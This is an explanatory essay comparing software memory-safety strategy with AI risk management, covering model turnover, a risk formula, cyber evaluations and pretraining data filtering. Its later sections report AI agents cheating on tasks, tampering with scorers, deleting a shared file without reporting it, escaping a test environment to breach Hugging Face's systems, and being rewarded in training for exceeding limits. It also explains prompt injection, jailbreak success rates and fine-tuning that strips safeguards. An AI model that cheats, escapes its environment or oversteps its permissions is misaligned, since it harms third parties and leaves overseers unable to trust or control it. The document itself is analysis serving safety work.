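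The number of fixes in Firefox doesn't fit the constant decay rate in Google's formula. At 25 fixes a month and a mean lifetime of 3.7 years, Firefox should have had about 1,100 findable flaws, with people removing about 2% of them a month. In April 2026 they removed 423, more than a third of that total. The decay rate therefore depends on how hard people look and what tools they use, as well as on the code.

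It is less clear whether Firefox had more flaws than its record suggested. At April's pace, 1,100 flaws would run out in less than three months, so high counts over a longer period would suggest that there were more. Mozilla had not yet exhausted the latent bugs when it published its account in May.

The new finds also suggest that "beyond current tools" often means that finding the flaw would take too much expert time. In an earlier post discussed in LWN's *Firefox* (2026), Mozilla reports that it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Such researchers are scarce, so many flaws survived because nobody had time to look for them.

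### Can developers clear the backlog once and for all?

The surge may make old code safer. Developers have to clear a backlog only once, because a fixed flaw stays fixed unless someone reintroduces it. Mozilla also plans to scan each change as it enters the code, so that fewer new flaws remain there. Carlini and colleagues expect AI search to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as fuzzing did, although attackers could have the advantage at first.

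In the example of 1,000 flaws, suppose a new tool arrives after five years and lets people find 150 of the 200 hidden flaws. Once they fix those and the 108 other findable flaws, 50 remain. The density has then fallen 20-fold, far more than Google's formula would give, so old code could end up safer than Google assumed.

This only works if someone fixes what the tools find. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and few open-source projects have that many. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that Anthropic's search of 281 open-source projects produced 23,019 candidate flaws. By May 22, maintainers had received 1,596 reports, and 97 fixes had gone into the projects' code. The main obstacle was a shortage of people to check the findings. Models have also become much better at exploiting flaws, so each unfixed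 flaw is more dangerous.

Some of the candidates will turn out to be false or minor. Outside firms confirmed 91% of the 1,900 they checked, but those were probably the most promising ones. The model's severity ratings are also open to dispute. Carlini and colleagues report that the experts they hired agreed exactly with 89% of the ratings in 198 reports. But Help Net Security reports that, of 27 flaws that later got CVE numbers, 13 turned out to be less severe than the model had rated them and one more severe. Only one of the eight flaws the model rated "critical" kept that rating.

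Developers may also have to clear a backlog of flaws more than once, because old code that has been through one generation of tools can still contain many flaws that the next will find. When large open-source projects took up modern fuzzers around 2016, Alexopoulos and colleagues would have expected a burst of very old flaws, followed by shorter lifetimes as the tools caught new flaws early. They saw neither in Linux, though the lifetimes may understate the benefit of fuzzing because most bugs that fuzzers find in Linux never get a CVE number. A researcher reported one batch of flaws in Linux's code for USB devices in 2017 and another in 2019, and a different fuzzing method later found still more in the same code.

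Developers can also turn a harmless old mistake into a dangerous one. Claude Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. The mistake dates from 2003, but it became a vulnerability only in 2010, when developers reorganised the code around it. Changing old code as little as possible therefore has some value, although it leaves every existing flaw in place.

Other defences don't require anyone to find each flaw. In JavaScript, many objects inherit their behaviour from shared objects called prototypes, so an attacker who alters a prototype can affect every object that inherits from it. Firefox runs websites' code in a restricted process and controls the browser from a more powerful one. In recent years, several outside researchers have used altered prototypes to break out of the restricted process into the more powerful one. Instead of fixing these problems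 one by one, Mozilla froze the prototypes in the more powerful process by default, so that attackers could no longer change them.

When Mozilla's engineers later read the logs of their AI search, they saw many attempts to escape this way that the frozen prototypes had stopped. AI did get past another structural defence, which isolates outside libraries within Firefox, through a gap in its checks. But freezing the prototypes, a retrofit to existing code, had blocked a whole line of attack before the search began, without anyone having to list the flaws it covered.

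## What corresponds to new code, old code and decay in AI?

Google's strategy for Android worked under four conditions. Flaws entered mainly with new code, and engineers repaired the old code while people were using it. New code did not inherit the old code's memory flaws, and the safer languages guaranteed against a whole class of mistakes.

In AI, the closest match for new code is a newly trained model, and the closest match for old code is a legacy model, though old datasets, graders and filters also count as old code. Decay has no close match. The match between code and models is loose because new code joins old code in the same program, while a new model usually replaces an old one. An Android phone runs its old and new code together, whereas most requests to an AI service go to a single model.

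### Does AI meet the four conditions?

About half of Android's memory bugs came from changes less than a year old, so safer new code could prevent many of them. For the same to be true of AI, most of the risk would have to arrive with each new model. That is plausible for dangers that grow with ability, such as a model breaking into company networks unaided when its predecessors could not. It is less plausible for misuse that older models already make easy, such as writing scam messages, because a new release adds little risk there. A company can also make an old model riskier without any training, for example by connecting it to a payment system.

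The repair of old code is harder to match in AI. Alexopoulos and colleagues measured lifetimes that end when a fix enters a project's code, and treated installation by users as a later phase. Such a fix changes a few lines and leaves the rest of the program alone. A developer can rarely correct a model's weights like that, because the fault isn't in any one place. The developer can train the model further, but the new version may behave differently in other ways too, so the developer has to test and release it again. The developer can also repair the software around the model, such as a filter or the system prompt. The condition can therefore hold for the software around a model that the developer hosts, but it mostly fails for the model itself.

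New code is also largely free of its neighbours' flaws. A Rust function does not acquire a buffer overflow from the C++ code next to it. The C++ code may still corrupt memory that the Rust function uses, but fixing the C++ code ends the danger. A new AI model, however, can learn a fault from old data, an old reward signal or an older model's output. The new weights then contain the fault, and cleaning the old data no longer removes it. GPT-6 Astra's training data included output from three earlier models, so faults can be passed on this way, although this doesn't show how many are. Wherever developers reuse much of their training pipeline, it is doubtful that a new model is largely free of older systems' flaws.

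The largest gap between software and AI is probably the guarantee that safe languages provide. Google distinguishes these languages from earlier methods by what engineers can claim afterwards. Fuzzing a program lets them list what they tried and found, whereas using a safe language lets them state what the program can and cannot do.

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why this kind of claim is hard to make about language models. In an SQL injection, an attacker types part of a command in SQL, a language for querying databases, into a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text so that the database never treats that text as a command.

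In a prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in something a language model will read. For example, a job applicant's CV might contain invisible text telling the recruiter's model to approve it. The model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one series of tokens and predicts what comes next, with no built-in separation between instructions and data. Developers can make the attack harder by training the model to prioritize the recruiter's request, but David C thinks they may never be able to rule it out as they can with SQL injection.

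Alignment training for problems other than prompt injection also works by making bad outputs less likely. Firmer assurances are possible for the software around the model. David C recommends giving a model no more powers than the person whose text it is reading. A model that reads a stranger's email then has no access to the payment system, whatever instructions the email contains. If that software works correctly, it limits what the model can do, even though nobody can be sure what the model will attempt.

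### Turnover takes the place of decay

A trained model does not wear out (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, 2026), and it doesn't improve with age either. A system trained in 2024 responds to a request today just as it did on its release. Filters can reduce the harm it does, but otherwise its risk falls only when people stop using it, either because they prefer another model or because the developer withdraws it. The counterpart of decay in AI is therefore turnover, the rate at which use moves from old components to new ones.

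When engineers fix flaws in old code, the code becomes safer even if nobody writes anything new. Moving users from an old AI model to a new one, by contrast, improves safety only to the extent that the new model is safer.

Turnover can look like repair, though. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily for a year for exposed servers running Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on one's own machine. The share of servers with a version old enough to have a flaw that could leak access tokens fell from 55% to 24% in seven months, mainly because new servers had newer software. For each of five flaws the researchers tracked, at most 2.9% of the affected internet addresses had upgraded by the end, while 30–65% had disappeared.

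Turnover didn't always help. The share of servers with an older flaw that let attackers run their own code rose from 7.9% to 9.3%, as servers running a version from 2024 kept appearing. These figures are for the software that runs the models, which is easier to update than the weights. They may also undercount upgrades, because a server that disappears from the scan may only have changed its address.

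Turnover among hosted models can be fast. Zhang and colleagues studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where application developers buy access to many companies' models. They looked at versions that were among the most capable tenth on sale when they arrived. After the first few weeks, the median version's share of revenue halved within 12 weeks. The pace varies by use. A version's share of role-play traffic took 29 weeks to halve, and its share of translation traffic did not fall. OpenRouter's customers can switch models by changing one piece of text in their code, so companies that have tested a model thoroughly within their own systems probably switch more slowly.

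Newer language models also fall out of scientific use faster. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked the use of 62 language models in research papers and found that the time a model's use stayed above half its peak was 23% shorter with each later year of release.

Developers can also force the change by retiring a hosted model. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examined updates that replaced retired models in open-source applications and estimated that 82% came after the shutdown date. Some of those applications were probably not in active use, but many users evidently wait until they have no choice. A developer can therefore speed up turnover by retiring its old models earlier. Google could not do the same with Android's old code because phones still needed it.

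Nobody can do this for weights that are already public, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that users can get around the built-in safeguards, for example by training the model further. Open-weight models may account for much of the use in some markets. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), closed models from the four leading US laboratories accounted for only 23% of OpenRouter's traffic by July 2026. Much of the other 77% will still move to newer models, since users of open weights also want better models, but someone who has stripped the safeguards from an old model has a reason to keep it.

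### A formula for the share of risk removed

A simple formula can combine these differences. It is an illustration with invented inputs, and no study has fitted it to data. Suppose that developers apply a safety measure to every new component from today and do nothing about the old ones. Four quantities then matter:

- e is the effectiveness of the measure, meaning the share of risk it removes from a new component that has inherited no flaws.
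- h is the share of that gain that developers lose because new components inherit old flaws.
- f is the share of today's risk that lies in components nobody will ever replace.
- d is the turnover rate for everything else.

Set today's risk at 1. Of this, f stays in old components for good. The remaining 1 − f moves to new components at the rate d, so after t years (1 − f) · exp(−dt) has yet to move. The part that has moved is 1 − f − (1 − f) · exp(−dt). The measure removes a share e of the risk there, less the fraction h that inherited flaws cancel out. The share of all risk removed is therefore

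e(1 − h)(1 − f − (1 − f) · exp(−dt))

The earlier example of a team that cut its new C++ by 80% is a special case of the formula, with e equal to 0.8, h and f equal to zero, and the decay rate of 1/2.5 a year in place of d. The formula gives a 69% fall in flaws after five years, the same as before.

For AI, suppose that half of the replaceable use moves to new components every six months. This is slower than on OpenRouter, to allow for less mobile customers. Then d is ln 2 / 0.5, or about 1.39 a year, and after two years only a sixteenth of the replaceable part is still in old components. Let the measure remove 80% of the risk, let inherited flaws cancel a fifth of the gain, and let a tenth of the risk lie in components that nobody replaces. The share removed is

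0.8 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.0625) = 0.54

or 54%.

Suppose AI had a measure as good as Rust. Vander Stoep says Rust reduces the density of memory flaws more than a thousandfold, so e is 0.999. With no inherited flaws and no permanent components, the same turnover gives 0.999 × 0.9375, or 94%. The exact strength of the guarantee makes little difference here, because even if Rust were only 30 times safer than C and C++, the most pessimistic estimate above, the result would be 91%.

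The next table starts from the 54% case and changes one input at a time. The middle column improves the input. The last column halves the effectiveness, the share of the gain that survives inheritance, the share of risk that is replaceable, or the speed of turnover.

| Input changed | Risk removed after two years, better value | Risk removed after two years, half as good |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness e, from 0.8 | 67% (e = 0.999) | 27% (e = 0.4) |
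| Loss to inherited flaws h, from 0.2 | 68% (h = 0) | 27% (h = 0.6) |
| Never replaced f, from 0.1 | 60% (f = 0) | 27% (f = 0.55) |
| Half-life of use, from six months | 57% (12 weeks) | 43% (12 months) |

Effectiveness and inherited flaws matter most because they leave the most room for improvement. Perfect effectiveness and no inherited flaws would raise the result from 54% to 84%, and replacing every old component as well would raise it to 94%. Faster turnover would add little, since nearly all replaceable use has already moved to new components after two years.

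Turnover matters much more over shorter periods. With the original inputs, the measure removes 29% of the risk after six months and 43% after a year, but it can never remove more than 57.6%. Software turns over more slowly, but Rust is more effective. Fast turnover can therefore make the AI measure look as good as Rust only for a while. With Rust's effectiveness and flaws that last 2.5 years on average, a new-first strategy removes 55% of memory flaws in two years, about the same as in the AI example, but 98% in ten.

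The 54% is also only slightly above half, and it drops below half if e is under 0.74, h is over 0.26, f is over 0.17 or the half-life is longer than about eight months. But a result below half could still count as "most" in the sense defined earlier, which compares the new-first strategy with everything developers could achieve. If measures on all components, new and old, would remove 80% of the risk, 54% is about two-thirds of the available reduction, and even 43% is slightly more than half.

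### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that new models would be as dangerous as old ones if developers took no safety measures. If new models could instead do three times as much harm, with the other inputs unchanged, doing nothing would raise the risk to 2.69 times today's level within two years. The measure would then remove 60% of that risk, because more of it would be in new models, but the remaining risk would still be 1.07 times today's. A new-first strategy can therefore remove a larger share of the risk even as the overall level rises.

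Growing use has a similar effect. On OpenRouter, total revenue rose about twelvefold during a typical leading model version's first year. The median version still on sale at the end of that year had lost more than 90% of its share, but its revenue had fallen only 8%. Prices rarely changed, so people were probably using it almost as much as before. An old model's share of use can therefore fall sharply while the number of harmful answers it gives stays about the same. Zhang and colleagues warn that OpenRouter's revenue grew faster than the largest developers' revenue, so an old version's use may drop much more elsewhere.

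Risk also may not be proportional to use. Most customers move to a new model because it is better or cheaper, but someone who wants help with a crime will look for the model that refuses least, which may be an old one if new models become safer. A small share of use could then account for a large share of the risk, and a half-life based on revenue would underestimate f and overestimate d.

Another assumption is that every developer adopts the measure. On OpenRouter, rivals' newer versions took about four-fifths of the share that a leading version lost. A developer that makes its next model safer therefore doesn't reach most of the customers who leave its old one. If only half of the use that moves goes to models with the measure, the 54% falls to 27%. Forced retirement may send fewer customers to rivals. Kim found that only 8% of the applications that named a replacement switched to another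 company.

Finally, the formula adds up the risks of separate components, but components work together, and sometimes harm occurs only if two of them fail. Suppose an old model gives a dangerous answer to one in 100 harmful requests, and an old filter misses one in ten of those answers. If the failures are independent, a dangerous answer gets through for one harmful request in 1,000. A new model that fails once in 500 harmful requests cuts this to one in 5,000, even with the old filter.

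In other systems, one weak part is enough for an attack to succeed. If a new model reads incoming documents and passes them to an old model that can make payments, an attacker may only need a document that fools the old model. New products can contain old models, as Claude Fable 5 did when it passed some requests to Claude Opus 4.8. The old model then stays in use even after every customer has moved to the new product.

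## Is most AI risk in the newest models?

Google started with new code because Android's memory bugs were concentrated there. Whether AI risk is concentrated in the newest models depends on the kind of harm. The newest models pose most of the danger of a highly capable automated cyberattack, at least for some months after each one appears. More ordinary failures, such as an agent cheating on a task, seem to depend more on who trained the model and how than on when it was trained.

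### Use, rate and harm

The risk that a model adds over a given period is roughly the product of three factors:

use × rate × harm

Use is the number of requests people make. Rate is the share of those requests in which the model misbehaves or someone misuses it. Harm is the average damage per such case. A new model can be better than its predecessor on one factor and worse on another.

In a hypothetical case, an old model answers 900 million requests a month, and one in 10,000 ends in harm. A new model answers 100 million, and one in 20,000 ends in harm. The old model causes 90,000 harmful cases a month and the new one causes 5,000. The new model accounts for more than half of the risk only if its average harmful case does over 18 times as much damage as the old model's.

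A gap that large is possible because the damage varies so much from case to case that a few very bad cases can easily outweigh thousands of small ones. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports from users whose AI agents misbehaved. About 79% describe negligible or minor harm, and 3.4% describe severe harm, meaning critical or irreversible damage. If a significant incident counts ten times as much as a minor one, and a severe incident ten times as much again, severe incidents account for about 62% of the total harm. These weights are invented, and nobody has verified the reports.

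### How much harm could the newest models do?

The best comparisons come from cybersecurity, because testers can give successive models the same task. Carlini and colleagues gave two Anthropic models known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs websites' code. The models had to turn these flaws into working exploits, which are attacks that run code of the attacker's choice. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice.

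Help Net Security reports that each model had 250 trials, five for each of 50 flaws. The success rates were therefore 72% and 0.8%. Every trial began with a known crash. Anthropic had also removed the browser's sandbox and other defences, so a success was not a complete attack on a Firefox user.

Carlini and colleagues found a similar gap in a wider test on about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs. They graded the worst failure each model could cause on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, full control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and no higher, while Mythos Preview took full control of ten programs. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically to do this. The ability came with general improvements in programming and reasoning, so a developer can't rule out such a jump by leaving hacking out of the training.

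A much smaller gain in skill could produce this 90-fold jump. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps and all of them have to work. A model that gets each step right 62% of the time will complete 0.8% of its attempts, while a model with a 97% success rate per step will complete 74%. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, found a much smaller gap between the same two models when it counted steps. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview completed 22. But an attacker has to complete all 32 steps to take over the network, and only Mythos Preview did so, in 3 of its 10 attempts.

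The network in the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) was meant to be much harder. The institute reviewed the security of the network's design and did not deliberately plant a way in. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that experts spent five months building the network, named Zero Energy, and expected it to hold for some time. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the previous generation, failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

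These results show what the models can do under favourable conditions. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A member of the public could not break into a real company just by pointing the released version at it. Still, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

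In other tests, the older model had some success too. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that involve real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top tier, "Elite". GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore also dangerous, even though it made no progress on Zero Energy.

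### Do newer models misbehave less often?

The newest models don't clearly misbehave more often than older ones. Gray Swan, a security startup, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them or acting without permission. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

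Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* averages each model's cheating rate over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models tested. At the other extreme, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also average 0.8%.

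The two models come from different companies and were built with different training data and methods, so this 78-fold gap should not be attributed to age. Gemini 3.8 Flash is also not especially old. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, it was one of the rivals OpenAI chose to compare with Astra at Astra's launch.

The rest of the ranking also suggests the developer matters more than the release date. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places. Open-weight models from three other companies were among the worst. Google released Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon within a week of each other in November 2026, yet Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs and Neon in 8.0%. Both did much better than Gemini 3.8 Flash, so Google may have made progress between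 generations, but the models may also differ in size and purpose.

A fairer test of age compares successive models from one developer on the same tasks. The AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* makes this comparison using hacking exercises in which a model must find a hidden piece of text without breaking the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. With 475 runs per model, differences of two or three percentage points could easily be due to chance, so there is no sign of a trend.

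The institute found no clear link between ability and cheating across developers either, and concludes that training methods have a large influence. It used another AI model to detect the attempts, which may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher. It also warns that a steady rate of cheating can become more dangerous as models improve. In one exercise that a setup mistake had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's systems. It failed because those systems were well secured, but a more capable model might have succeeded.

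Developers report improvements from one model to the next. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting the boundaries of a task. But Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that independent testers still caught Astra going beyond what they had asked for. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also describes it as unclear whether gains in ability bring matching gains in safety, partly because of evaluations that each cover only one kind of input or threat.

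### When the rate falls and the harm rises

OpenAI's last two generations show that a newer model can accept fewer harmful requests but do more harm with those it accepts. On OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%. The share that got through fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%, but Astra can do far more with the requests it accepts.

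For each model, the table shows the share of jailbreaks that get through multiplied by the model's success rate on a task. The result is only a rough guide because the two figures come from separate tests and the calculation leaves out the classifiers around the models.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 41% × 14% = 5.7% | 8.5% × 63% = 5.4% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 41% × 15% = 6.2% | 8.5% × 30% = 2.6% |
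| FrontierCyber, hard | 41% × 17% = 7.0% | 8.5% × 39% = 3.3% |
| Zero Energy | 41% × 0% = 0% | 8.5% × 100% = 8.5% |

The new model is about as safe as the older one, or safer, on tasks that the older one could sometimes do, but it accounts for all the risk on the task that only it could do. A release can therefore add a new danger even while better refusals reduce existing ones.

The result also depends on how persistent the attacker is. Suppose someone tries ten different jailbreaks, each with an independent chance of success. At least one works 59% of the time with Astra and more than 99% of the time with GPT-5.6 Sol. With ten attempts, Astra is the more dangerous model in every row. On the easy challenges, for example, the attacker succeeds 37% of the time with Astra and 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer therefore has to detect repeated attempts as well as refuse individual requests. OpenAI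 makes Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Some of the newest models have no customers, and one of them was behind the most serious incident of this kind in 2026. Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that a system of autonomous AI agents had broken into part of the company's infrastructure and gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and it did not yet know whose AI model the agents were running on.

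Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes the company naming GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". In its later technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the attack to the second model, which it describes as a research prototype it never intended to release. The prototype was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a few OpenAI staff used it, and the company had trained it to persist at long tasks and work with other agents.

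OpenAI was measuring the models' hacking ability at the time, in an environment it had meant to isolate from the internet. It had disabled some safeguards to see what the models could really do. Many of the tasks may have been impossible, since no model has ever solved 198 of the 898. The agents kept trying, found a way onto the internet and guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers. They then ran their own code on 41 parts of Hugging Face's production system and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, which draws on an independent review by the research groups METR and Redwood Research.

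The break-in happened during testing, but training had helped to cause it. Before the full report came out, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) had suspected that the model was still in training and had not yet learned to hold back. When OpenAI searched its records, it found training tasks in which a model had gone outside its permitted limits to get an answer and been rewarded for it. This kind of cheating became more common as training went on.

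Customers could already use GPT-5.6 Sol, but the copies in the attack ran without the usual classifiers and with other safeguards reduced. OpenAI later tested the effect of the missing safeguards in preliminary experiments. When it added the system prompt and software that surround models in Codex, its programming product, the models' tendency to break into systems outside their task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. The same weights can therefore be far more dangerous inside a developer's laboratory than in a product.

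"New" therefore has to include models that nobody has released, even those that nobody plans to release. A developer that begins its safety work shortly before a launch would have missed the prototype. So would a calculation of risk based on customers' use, because no customers used it. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that agents from Anthropic had also broken into outside companies from supposedly secure internal environments.

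OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and testing. It estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company also plans to evaluate the alignment of models it uses only internally, including those whose output trains other models. These measures start well before release, at the stage when the prototype developed its behavior.

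### Safeguards that depend on ability

Developers' safety frameworks deal mainly with the harm factor. They set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. GPT-5.6 Sol and a few earlier models had a High rating, and Astra was the first model that OpenAI thought might be Critical, according to SiliconANGLE.

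OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI stepped up the testing of its safeguards and security controls once it could no longer rule out that Astra met this standard.

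Companies can also limit use at first, while potential harm is at its highest. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits was one of the main reasons Anthropic gave it only to selected partners. Astra also went first to a limited set of organisations, but OpenAI planned to open it to paying ChatGPT users within days.

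Under such a framework, older models keep the safeguards that suit their abilities. Astra's arrival did not make GPT-5.6 Sol more capable, so it gave OpenAI no reason to move the older model up to Critical. Anthropic seems to reason similarly when it routes blocked cybersecurity requests from Claude Fable 5 to the older Claude Opus 4.8. This makes sense for the most severe attacks, because an attacker gains little from a model that can't carry them out.

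Securing the newest models first makes less sense for attacks that older models can also carry out. Anthropic found that its publicly available models could also build exploits with their safeguards off, though fewer than Mythos Preview could. A threshold based on ability also leaves out how many people use a model and how often it goes wrong. A widely used model can do a lot of damage without exceptional ability, as the harms linked to OpenAI's GPT-4o suggest.

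Strong safeguards can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines.

Attackers can also download open-weight models, which limits how long a dangerous ability stays confined to the newest closed models. In 2025 the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and by early 2026 the gap had narrowed. The institute cautions that this doesn't show whether open-weight developers will match more recent jumps, such as Mythos Preview's. But if they stayed six months behind, anyone could download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by about May 2027 and run it without the safeguards OpenAI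 built for Astra.

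## Can safety be built into new models as memory safety is built into new code?

Filters and monitors around a model protect only the copies that its developer runs. If safety were part of the weights, as memory safety is part of ordinary Rust code, it would go wherever the weights go. So far no training method achieves this for a model's behaviour. The closest approach is keeping dangerous material out of the training data, which can leave a model without knowledge of a subject but can't give it good aims. Training a model's aims makes misbehaviour rarer, sometimes much rarer, but doesn't rule it out.

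### A guarantee and a lower rate

Rust's guarantee covers every input, whereas a developer can only test a trained model in a sample of situations and count the failures. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without misbehaving, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, because a model with that rate would pass all 1,000 tests about 5% of the time. In a million similar situations, it could misbehave about 3,000 times.

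That estimate also assumes that the later situations resemble the tests. Attackers look for ones that don't, and ordinary users come across them by accident. Nobody can list the places where a trained model might fail. Rust code has flaws too, perhaps a few per million lines at worst, but most of the known ones involve unsafe code, which programmers must mark and reviewers can search for.

Training methods can still differ greatly in how close they come to what memory safety does for new code. The important differences are whether a method excludes a behaviour or makes it rarer, whether the effect lasts through further training, and how much ability the model loses.

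### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

If a developer removes all text about a dangerous subject before pretraining, the model may never learn it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, using biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each and varied the data between models.

Their filter works in two steps. First, a program searches every document for terms from a list, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the pretraining documents pass this step. A small classifier then checks the rest and removes those it rates as dangerous. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes everything the word search flags, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The researchers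 made up for the removed text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

The team measured what the models knew with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test whose questions are fairly harmless but draw on related knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored about the same as chance on this version, and the researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

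O'Brien and colleagues compared the filter with circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after pretraining. Circuit breaking trains small additions to the network that scramble the model's internal activity on dangerous topics and leave other activity alone. As long as nobody altered the models, the two methods did about equally well, with circuit breaking slightly better on the multiple-choice questions and filtering slightly better on the harder version.

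The difference appeared when the researchers trained the models further, using up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of text on the subject they had filtered out. Earlier add-on safeguards had failed within several hundred steps, but the filtered models held up much longer. Circuit breaking failed quickly even when the extra training used general text unrelated to biology, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. A plausible reason is that circuit breaking hides knowledge that is still in the weights, so a little training uncovers it, whereas an attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject.

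Teaching it is possible, though, and the whole attack took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues expect the main obstacle to be getting good training data, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Text about actual weapons might be even harder to assemble.

A filtered model can also use information supplied in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and included the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted this attack, which is a good argument for using the two together. But no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who trained the model further and then supplied the text.

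Filtering therefore excludes knowledge that the model would otherwise store in its weights. It acts before the flaw exists, as a memory-safe language does, but it offers no proof that the knowledge is absent, because a filter misses some documents. The evidence also comes from small models that had little knowledge to begin with, and a much larger model might learn more from the documents the filter misses.

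Filtering makes a model less useful to people with good reasons to ask about the missing material, since the same facts may help someone develop a vaccine. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company hosting a filtered model could let trusted users connect it to a database of that material. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Anthropic, 2026) studies another approach, which confines such knowledge to particular modules of the network that a developer can switch on or off. A company hosting the model could then give different customers different access. Someone who downloads the weights would get the modules too, unless the developer left them out.

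Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Facts about a particular virus appear in a small share of documents. But hacking ability can come from general programming skill, as it did in Claude Mythos Preview, so removing a small set of documents would not prevent it.

### Why a filter can't supply good aims

Filtering toxic text out of training data has had less encouraging results than O'Brien and colleagues got with biology. Two other teams found that their filtered models, after safety training, were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues ran more attacks on one team's models and found that filtering didn't consistently help them resist further training either.

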